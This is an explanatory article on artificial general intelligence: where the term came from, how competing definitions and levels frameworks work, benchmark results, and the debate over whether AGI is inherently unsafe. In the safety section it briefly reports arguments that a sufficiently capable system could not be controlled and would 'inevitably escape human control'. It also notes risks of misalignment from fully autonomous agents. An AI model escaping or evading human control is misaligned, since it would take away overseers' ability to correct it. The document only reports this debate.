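# Artificial general intelligence: what it means, and why some argue that building it is inherently unsafe

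## What "artificial general intelligence" means and where the term came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most or all intellectual tasks. Researchers disagree about how many tasks the system must handle, which people it should be compared with, and whether good results are enough or it must also learn new things as readily as a person does. AGI is usually contrasted with narrow systems, such as chess programs, which developers build and evaluate for one task or a small, fixed set of tasks. Several companies have made AGI their stated goal. Some critics argue that nobody should build it because no precaution would make it safe.

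### Breadth and skill

The word "general" refers to a system's generality, or how many kinds of task it can do. Its performance is how well it does each task, usually compared with a stated group of people. A system can be high in one and low in the other. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models were general but "barely articulate", as the science journalist George Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in September 2026.

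Breadth also comes in degrees. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played only chess. AlphaZero, a later program from Google, reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi. *AI as IA* (2025) classes both as "domain-specific" superintelligences, with Deep Blue the narrower. The scale has no obvious upper end, since every real system will handle some problems better than others.

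Two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time already qualified, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. They were judging breadth, so anyone who also requires expert performance across the whole range of tasks would have rejected their conclusion about the same models.

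### From predicting text to acting

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. In the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words). An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the network would have given the correct word a higher probability. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct word. The error is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, developers repeat this process over billions or trillions of examples, and a training run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised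 chips.

People have written down much of their intellectual work, and predicting that text well takes some of the abilities that produced it, even though that procedure doesn't specify tasks such as translation, arithmetic or programming. A model needs a little French to continue "the French word for cheese is", and some sense of what the next step should be to continue a half-finished proof or program. A user can then phrase almost any request as text whose natural continuation is the answer.

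Agüera y Arcas goes further and suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it opens the way to a broader capacity. This is false of people. Musser points out that someone with brain damage can lose the use of words and still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning. Whether that explanation is right remains open, but the models can plainly attempt a very wide range of requests.

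After the first stage, a model only continues text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code works. The result is a general-purpose model, which people can put to many uses that its developer did not specify in advance. A model can be general-purpose without being AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt it to several problems, but hardly anyone would call it AGI.

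The reward used to train a model is a proxy for what its developers want. A model trained on human ratings learns to produce what raters score highly, which may differ from what is true or useful. Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend, and it matters more once the system can take actions.

Developers enable a model to act by surrounding it with software called scaffolding, which gives it tools such as a web browser, a file store or a command line. Suppose a user asks why a program crashed. The model, which is still predicting text, writes a command to open a file. The scaffolding runs the command and adds the result to the text that the model is continuing. The model then writes another command, and the process repeats until it reports that it has finished. A system that pursues a goal over many steps in this way is called an agent.

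Developers compare models and agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Testing a calculator involves nearly the same tasks as using it, but a benchmark for a general-purpose model samples from a range of uses that nobody has written down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be afterwards.

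### An old ambition and a new name

The founders of AI research took generality for granted, so they did not need the word "general". In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wanted machines that would use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. They planned a two-month study by ten men, and thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a summer. Three years later, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that "in a visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied" (quoted in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, 2025).

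It did not come on that schedule. Funders lost patience in the 1970s, confidence collapsed again in the late 1980s, and researchers moved to separate problems, such as speech recognition, where they could show results. Ben Goertzel, who still talked of building thinking machines in the 1990s, told Musser that anyone who did so then was taken for "a nutcase".

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud was warning about war, and examined how new technology would affect the balance between armed states. He used the phrase to mean machines that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise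 need a person. He focused on what would happen when such machines replaced people. People had limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War because they tire, make mistakes, go home to rest and resist being herded into senseless wars. An automated military would not have these limits, and rival states would feel pressure to start their build-up first.

The people who popularized the term did not know about Gubrud. Goertzel wrote in an August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book in about 2002 under the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the other suggestions less. Peter Voss, who also took part in the discussion, gave a slightly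 different account in an interview with Intel, saying that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the name together. The two accounts agree on the book and the approximate date.

At this stage, AGI referred to a kind of research. In *Artificial general intelligence*, the book that resulted, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that they were naming a body of work that differed from ordinary AI research because it was "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". *Introduction*, a later overview of the field by Wang and Goertzel, likewise defined AGI as research and development that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability. Neither description gives a threshold that a machine would have to meet to count as AGI.

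A community formed quickly. In MIRI's 2013 interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel recalled a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and a full conference in Memphis in 2008. At the workshop, he learned how many AI researchers had been pursuing AGI projects privately and keeping quiet for fear of their reputations. He acknowledged that one of his main aims had been to attract money and collaborators for his own work.

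Companies turned the name of a research field into the name of a goal. Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and others. A magazine profile republished by the Society of Petroleum Engineers describes Hassabis stalling in mid-sentence before he said "AGI" aloud at a conference in August 2010. By 2018 the embarrassment had gone. OpenAI stated in its charter that year that its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which, unlike the earlier descriptions, sets a threshold for performance.

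OpenAI's emphasis on AGI has since wavered. Taylor repeated the mission in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) in March 2026, but OpenAI published principles the following month that, as Heise noted in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), gave AGI less prominence than the charter had. By September, executives at OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia were saying that AGI was here, without giving a definition or a test.

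### Superintelligence, strong AI and consciousness

Superintelligence is a higher standard than AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. The mathematician I. J. Good described a similar "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. A system that equalled an ordinary professional at every intellectual task would meet many definitions of AGI but fall far short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

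In practice, people conflate AGI with superhuman AI, and carelessness isn't the only reason. *Nanotechnology and International Security* already argued that a machine that reasoned only as well as a person would do so without tiring, and with direct access to databases and fast calculation. Its owners could make as many copies as manufacturing allowed, without spending twenty years educating each one. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability," Gubrud concluded. If that is right, something superhuman could follow soon after AGI. But this is an argument about what would follow from AGI, and a definition that included it would assume its conclusion.

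The phrase "strong AI" is also confusing, because it has two meanings. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used it for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI, but the philosopher John Searle had already used it for the thesis, which he rejected, that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Goertzel avoided the phrase partly because of this ambiguity and partly because its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed to belittle systems like Deep Blue.

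AGI is defined here by what a system can do. Gubrud wrote that such systems need not be conscious, or have any other competence that their work does not require. Whether a machine is conscious matters a great deal to how people should treat it, but much less to how dangerous it is, since an attack does the same damage whether or not the machine that planned it felt anything.

### What it means to call AGI unsafe

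People who say that AGI is unsafe may be asserting any of several things, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

The strongest claim is that AGI is inherently unsafe, so that building it more carefully would not remove the danger. The two main arguments for this claim start from different properties of the system. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue from generality, saying that a system with no defined purpose has no defined conditions under which engineers could test it. Others argue from performance, saying that people could not control a system sufficiently more capable than themselves. Gubrud reported a version of this second argument in 1997, that machines "will inevitably escape human control". The argument from generality, if it is sound, applies to weak systems as well as strong ones, while the argument from performance may not apply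 to a system that is broad but mediocre.

Accidents alone cannot show that building artificial general intelligence is inherently unsafe, because a defender can always blame them on poor engineering. A critic has to show that the problem comes from generality or capability itself and would remain even with better methods.

A more modest claim is that AGI is unsafe if its builders are careless. The AI companies' official view is close to this. In its charter, OpenAI says it will try to "directly build safe and beneficial AGI", an aim that makes sense only if care can succeed. In *Our principles* (2026), it expects that it will at times have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". The disagreement is then about how much care is enough, who checks it, and whether a company in a race will take it. A company's public statements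 are weak evidence either way about whether it will take that care. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, noticed that the 2024 version no longer mentioned safety, but the 2026 principles do mention it.

Gubrud's fear is closer to this claim than to the first. The machines he describes obey orders, and the danger comes from the states that give those orders. Better engineering would not help, but he thought arms control and an international security system might. "Care" therefore has to include the institutions around a system as well as its design.

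Finally, some critics argue that trying to build AGI does harm now, whatever it eventually produces. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call the term "a vague signifier" that helps technology executives avoid accountability while they collect private investment and public money. Their criticism does not depend on AGI being possible, and they deny that the term refers to any particular imminent technology. The criticism would still apply if AGI were proven to be perfectly controllable, and someone could accept it without believing that losing control of a machine is a real danger.

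## Definitions by the work a system can do

Some people complain that "AGI" is vague. One response is to specify the work a system must be able to do, then test whether it can do it. The best-known definitions from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both take this approach. Only the results count, not how the system works inside, but someone still has to choose the tasks and the standard.

### "Any task a human can do"

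The shortest definition of this kind is that an AGI can do any intellectual task that a human can do. Legg and Goertzel popularized a version in which the machine can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. In the Google DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI" (2023), Morris and colleagues, including Legg himself, objected that this wording doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

No single person can do everything that people can do, so a definition that compares a system with a human depends on which human it means. If it means a typical adult, the system need not be able to audit a bank or translate Hungarian. If it means the best person at each task, the system has to equal the top specialists in every field, which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. A middle standard compares the system on each task with people who have learned to do it.

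The people an AI system is compared with also have tools. Morris and colleagues argue that comparing a self-driving car with someone driving without any modern safety aids would not be very informative, because real drivers have them. By the same logic, the right comparison for an AI system in 2026 may be a professional who also uses AI. That standard is much harder to meet, and it rises whenever AI improves.

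Definitions also differ on whether physical work counts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests for AGI, including writing a 10,000-line program without bugs and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Of these two, only the cooking test requires a robot. Robots have lagged behind software, so people who count physical work will probably date AGI later than those who leave it out.

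A definition based on what a system can do also needs to say how often the system must succeed, since nobody gets a task right every time. One bad answer in ten may be tolerable when suggesting headlines but not when calculating drug doses. The definition also needs a limit on cost, because otherwise a system that did a lawyer's work for ten times a lawyer's fee would meet it without putting any lawyers out of work.

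These choices greatly affect predictions. A report from the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), compared two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, even though jobs consist of tasks. Sarma and colleagues read the second question as also requiring economic deployment, which could explain some of the 69-year gap. But they add that rewording a question about the same milestone can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. The survey predates the advances of 2026, so its results are better evidence of how wording affects forecasts than of when either milestone will be reached.

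### Definitions by paid work

Paid work offers a ready-made list of tasks for testing AI. In a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text with both. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. He suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

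"Acceptably" roughly means at whatever success rate an employer would tolerate. The weakness of this measure is that thousands of separate narrow systems could raise the fraction of jobs machines can do without any of them being general. Nilsson instead argued for educable systems that could learn any of these jobs.

OpenAI's charter sets a higher standard. A system must be "highly autonomous" and must outperform people at "most economically valuable work". A system that does a job only acceptably, or does it very well but needs a person to direct it, does not qualify. "Most" allows for some failures, but it could refer to most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid, and a system could meet the standard on one of these measures and miss it on another. The price of a task also tends to fall when machines take it over, so what counts as economically valuable work changes as AI improves.

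Morris and colleagues point out that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. They concede that these may count indirectly, since creativity helps sell books and a chief executive may need emotional intelligence. They also doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because it closed its robotics division in 2021, but the closure is weak evidence of what the charter's writers had in mind in 2018.

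OpenAI has not always defined AGI in the same words. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor work. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model probably marked the onset of AGI, and Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, presented this claim alongside the charter's definition. Yet OpenAI reported no Astra score on GDPval, its own benchmark of paid work, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026) noted. Such a score would have been among the most relevant results for judging Astra against the charter's definition.

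For several years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a clause under which Microsoft would lose those rights once AGI arrived. The charter's wording was too loose to settle when that had happened. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

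Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but it depends on prices, competition and law as well as on what a system can do. A narrow system with a monopoly could pass this test, and a far more capable system might never pass if its rivals were equally good. Morris and colleagues had criticised a smaller version of the idea, the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test", which gives an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. They warned that targeting profit alone could introduce alignment problems.

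In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In February 2026 they said that the contractual definition had not changed. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and that its own licence, no longer exclusive, would run through 2032. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. So by the time OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" that September, a claim to have reached AGI no longer put Microsoft's rights at risk.

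### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues wanted a scale rather than a single finishing line. They reviewed nine earlier definitions, including the Turing test and the charter, and drew six principles from them:

1. Judge capabilities, not processes. A system need not think like a person or be conscious.
2. Measure both generality and performance. A model that attempts every kind of mathematics but is often wrong does not qualify on breadth alone.
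3. Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help.
4. Judge potential, not deployment. Law or custom may keep a capable system out of a job.
5. Choose test tasks that resemble real ones people value, even if they are harder to score. Morris and colleagues call this "ecological validity".
6. Describe a path, not just an endpoint, as engineers do with levels of driving automation.

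The second and sixth principles lead to a table with performance in the rows and generality in the columns. A narrow system performs a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | No threshold | Calculator, compiler | People doing tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
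| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | Superintelligence, not yet achieved |

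These placements come from Morris and colleagues, who assessed the language models in 2023. A September 2025 revision renamed Level 4, originally called "Virtuoso", and still listed Competent AGI as not yet achieved.

"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The comparison group is therefore fairly clear, but the choice of tasks is less so. A system is a Competent AGI if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on a large enough share of some set of tasks. Morris and colleagues specify neither the set nor the share. They write of "most" cognitive tasks in one place, and in another expect the share to be a very high percentage but probably not 100%.

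Morris and colleagues put a calculator at Level 0 because it isn't AI, although by the table's percentile thresholds it would be a Superhuman narrow system. Their reason is a judgement about the kind of machine it is, which doesn't fit well with their first principle. AlphaFold is easier to classify as a Superhuman narrow system, because it predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists and has only that one job.

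GPT-6 Astra belongs in the general column, but its row is harder to choose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and the model helped to prove a new result about the gaps between prime numbers. For tasks like these, Exceptional or Superhuman seems right. On AutomationBench, which tests office work across several applications, it scored 41.4%. That figure is the share of tasks completed. Converting it to a percentile of office workers would require results from skilled people on the same tasks, which OpenAI's table of scores does not include.

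A general system's level is the minimum it must reach across most tasks, so Astra's best results cannot raise its level very far. Astra is at least an Emerging AGI. Whether it is a Competent one depends on *T* and *s*, so two people could agree on every score and still assign it different levels. OpenAI has since released a stronger model, which its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as better at professional work, but higher scores will not supply the missing list of tasks.

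Autonomy has a separate scale, because people can decide to use a capable system in a limited way:

| Autonomy level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts, for example with a grammar checker |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked, such as summarizing documents |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and coordinate their goals |
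| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and a person guides it or does sub-tasks |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous |

Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy feasible but does not require them. A system that works only as a consultant could therefore be an AGI under this definition, but not under the charter's, which requires high autonomy. Morris and colleagues associate consultants with risks such as over-trust, and full autonomy with misalignment and the concentration of power. They expected full autonomy to become workable only at about the Exceptional level, but developers already sell agents that work through long tasks alone. These agents still fail at many of those tasks.

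### Degrees of generality

Having only two columns is a problem, since Deep Blue and the broader AlphaZero both count simply as "narrow". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting an agent's impact requires knowing how general it is. They propose five levels, above a zero for systems that can do nothing in any domain:

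- G.1, single speciality: the agent masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer its ability even to closely related ones.
- G.2, task domain mastery: it masters a family of similar tasks, such as board games.
- G.3, multiple task domain mastery: it succeeds in domains that call for different abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones.
- G.4, majority task domain mastery: it succeeds in most domains of human cognitive work.
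- G.5, fully general: it can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile agents on four scales: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much an agent can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. On the generality scale, they place AlphaGo at G.1 and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3. The scale would also separate Deep Blue from AlphaZero, which fits G.2.

The objection applies more to the table than to the idea behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, which is already a matter of degree. Five levels record that range better than two columns, but whether a system has mastered "the majority" of domains still depends on whether law counts as one domain or twenty, and G.5 is again "any task a human can do". Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), starts instead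 from a classification of human mental abilities.

### High averages and unfinished jobs

These definitions do not list the tasks a system must be able to do, but benchmarks of professional work test a sample of them. Their headline scores are easy to misread because only some benchmarks give credit for partly finished work.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on tasks based on real workflows at Zapier, a company that connects business applications. A single task may involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging service. The agent has to work out how to operate each one, follow a policy document and ignore misleading records. A program then checks whether the right data ended up in the right places. The public version has 600 tasks, and according to *AssetForge* (2026) the official score gives no partial credit, counting only tasks that the agent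 completes in full on its first trial. In April 2026 the best models scored below 10%. Astra scored 41.4% in September, a rapid improvement, but it still failed more than half the tasks.

Agents' Last Exam reports both kinds of score. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, worked with more than 250 professionals, who contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks. The agent receives the instructions and input files on a virtual computer with the necessary software. Each task earns between 0 and 1, usually from a program that compares the output with a reference answer. The mean score averages these marks, while the full-pass rate counts only perfect ones. The strongest set-up in June 2026 was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in Codex, the company's coding agent:

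| Difficulty | Mean score | Full-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest tier | 64.7% | 38.1% |
| Middle tier | 36.0% | 22.7% |
| Hardest tier | 11.2% | 0% |

Overall, the agent fully passed 24% of the tasks. The gap between the two columns implies that, in the easiest tier, it earned an average of about 43% of the available credit on the tasks it did not pass. Much of that work was probably partly right, but it may be of little use to an employer who has to find the errors.

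The gap widens as jobs get longer. Suppose a job has 50 steps and an agent gets each one right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. It gets 98% of steps right on average, but its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. Real errors are not independent, because an agent that notices a mistake can fix it, and one that misunderstands the instructions may get everything wrong. Still, the calculation shows how a system can be very good at the parts of a job and unreliable at the whole.

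The newest figures are harder to interpret. OpenAI reports 59.3% for Astra on Agents' Last Exam, but its table of scores does not show which measure it used. The same table gives 48.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for which Sun and colleagues found a full-pass rate of 22%. The gap suggests that OpenAI's measure includes partial credit, though a difference in set-up could also explain it. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary desktop software, Astra's 72.6% is explicitly a partial score, so it does not show how many of the tasks, which took about 40 minutes each, Astra finished.

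People would not necessarily pass all of these tests. The professionals had completed their own projects, but an accountant would not be expected to do an engineer's. The agents also had at most five hours per task, although only 3.8% of runs hit that limit. Still, given the full-pass rates, a mean score of 65% does not mean that an agent can do 65% of the jobs.

Loosely specified work is harder to test than long work, because a benchmark needs answers that someone can check. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task. They prefer asking the agent to reproduce an existing game, so that a program can compare the copy with the original. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and expert graders judged 89% of its public subset to be well specified, according to *DAYJOB* (2026). By contrast, an employee whose manager says "sort out last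 month's complaints" has to find out what the manager wants, which complaints matter and when the job is done.

The evidence about such work is therefore indirect. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of one agent, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They blame a lack of specialist knowledge. The agent wrote improvised scripts where a professional would have used the proper software. If agents misjudge what a job requires even when an expert has written out the instructions, vaguer instructions should give them more chances to do so. OpenAI says Astra is better than earlier models at filling routine gaps and at asking a question when the answer could change the outcome. An agent that did this reliably would have one of the metacognitive skills Morris and colleagues require.

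## Definitions by mental abilities and by speed of learning

Definitions based on work don't distinguish between an agent that fails to finish a job because it reasoned badly and one that fails because it forgot something it found out an hour earlier. Some researchers instead define AGI by the mental abilities that people use in all kinds of work. Others object that developers can train a machine to have almost any particular skill, so they would rather measure how efficiently it learns new ones.

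### Ten mental abilities

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a common factor he called *g*, for "general intelligence". Raymond Cattell later separated fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has accumulated. An adolescent may be as good as an adult at solving a new puzzle but will usually know less.

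The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges these ideas in a hierarchy. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with *g* at the top, 16 broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Psychologists built the hierarchy by factor analysis. They gave many people many tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people did well. If vocabulary scores track history scores more closely than they track scores for mentally rotating shapes, vocabulary and history probably draw on a shared ability.

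Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used this theory of human abilities to set a standard for machines. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They dropped six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and grouped the rest into ten domains. Each domain contributes up to 10 percentage points to an "AGI score", and 100% means AGI.

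| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip, inferring a rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping track of a list or a film | 2 | 4 |
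| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain has narrower parts. Induction, for example, is worth four of the ten points for reasoning, and GPT-5 earned two. Adaptation is worth one point and covers exercises like the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person infers an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. GPT-5 did not earn that point.

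Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. A developer therefore can't easily inflate the score by training on the questions. But grading takes judgement, and two people could give the same system different scores.

GPT-5 lost 43 points, ten of them in long-term memory storage, the only domain in which it scored zero. The tasks there include recalling an address someone mentioned earlier in the day and applying a person's preferences without a reminder. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it holds new information only in its context window, the text it can process at one time, and loses that information when the text is removed.

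GPT-5 lost another seven points on speed. It read, wrote and calculated quickly, but earned no points on the seven other measures, including reaction time and pointer movement. It also lost all four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements made confidently. Most of the other points it lost involved images and sound.

These failings are not equally serious. An assistant that moves a mouse pointer slowly is a nuisance, but one that forgets everything overnight has to be retrained every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but they accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

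Developers can often work around a missing ability, for example by putting a whole codebase into the context window so that the model doesn't have to remember it, or by letting the model search the web instead of relying on recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. Long contexts take a lot of computation, and they do not scale to tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience. But people also keep diaries and look things up. If a system could pass all the memory tasks by using a well-kept file of notes, it would be odd to lower its score for using the file.

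A deeper problem is that human test scores may not mean the same thing for machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts the century of research behind such tests as a strength of the definition, but that research concerns what the scores show about people. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet points out that many people in the 1970s thought chess captured all of rational thought. Human players do use planning, learning and perception, but the computer Deep Blue won by a shortcut that needed few of these general abilities. A machine could likewise pass a short test of memory or reasoning without having the everyday ability that the same result would predict in a person. Testing dozens of narrow abilities makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

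### When an average hides a weakness

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% overall and zero on long-term memory storage, which would give it a kind of amnesia. They therefore advise publishing the whole profile alongside the total score.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed changing the average instead. The ordinary average lets a strength in one domain make up for a failure in another, and Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in all of them. The replacement starts from a family of averages called generalized means:

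AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in each domain, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of domains. The exponent p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p falls, the lowest scores reduce the result more. At p = 0 the formula would involve dividing by zero, so mathematicians use the value it approaches as p nears 0. This is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores.

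Suppose a system scores 60% in nine domains and zero in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 9 × 60% ÷ 10, or 54%. Its geometric mean is zero, and would still be zero if the other nine scores were perfect, because a geometric mean multiplies the scores together.

Fourati averages the results for every p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 about 24%. (Fourati starts from an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published total.) A system with perfect scores in nine domains and zero in the tenth would score about 38%, compared with 90% under the original definition.

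Fourati replaces any score of zero with one millionth to keep a single zero from making a result zero. This substitution can have a large effect because the tenth root of a millionth is about a quarter. In the example above, it raises the geometric mean from zero to about 16%, while using one billionth would give about 8%. Fourati also reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, and that figure comes mostly from the substitution. The overall 24% is much less sensitive to the substitution because nearly all of it comes from values of p above zero.

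To support the stricter measure, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored roughly 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, and that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on unrelated scales can be close by coincidence.

How much a single zero should lower the overall score depends on which ability is missing. A deaf person might score close to zero on auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. Someone who couldn't form new memories would have far more trouble keeping a job. Fourati's argument is convincing for memory and much less so for hearing, but the formula treats the two identically.

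### Comparison with a sample of people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026, divides cognition into ten faculties and gives no total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and self-restraint. Problem solving and social cognition draw on several of the others. The list leaves out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but DeepMind wants evaluators to measure it separately.

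They propose a protocol with three stages:

1. Test the system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
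3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms, and plot the ten results as a profile.

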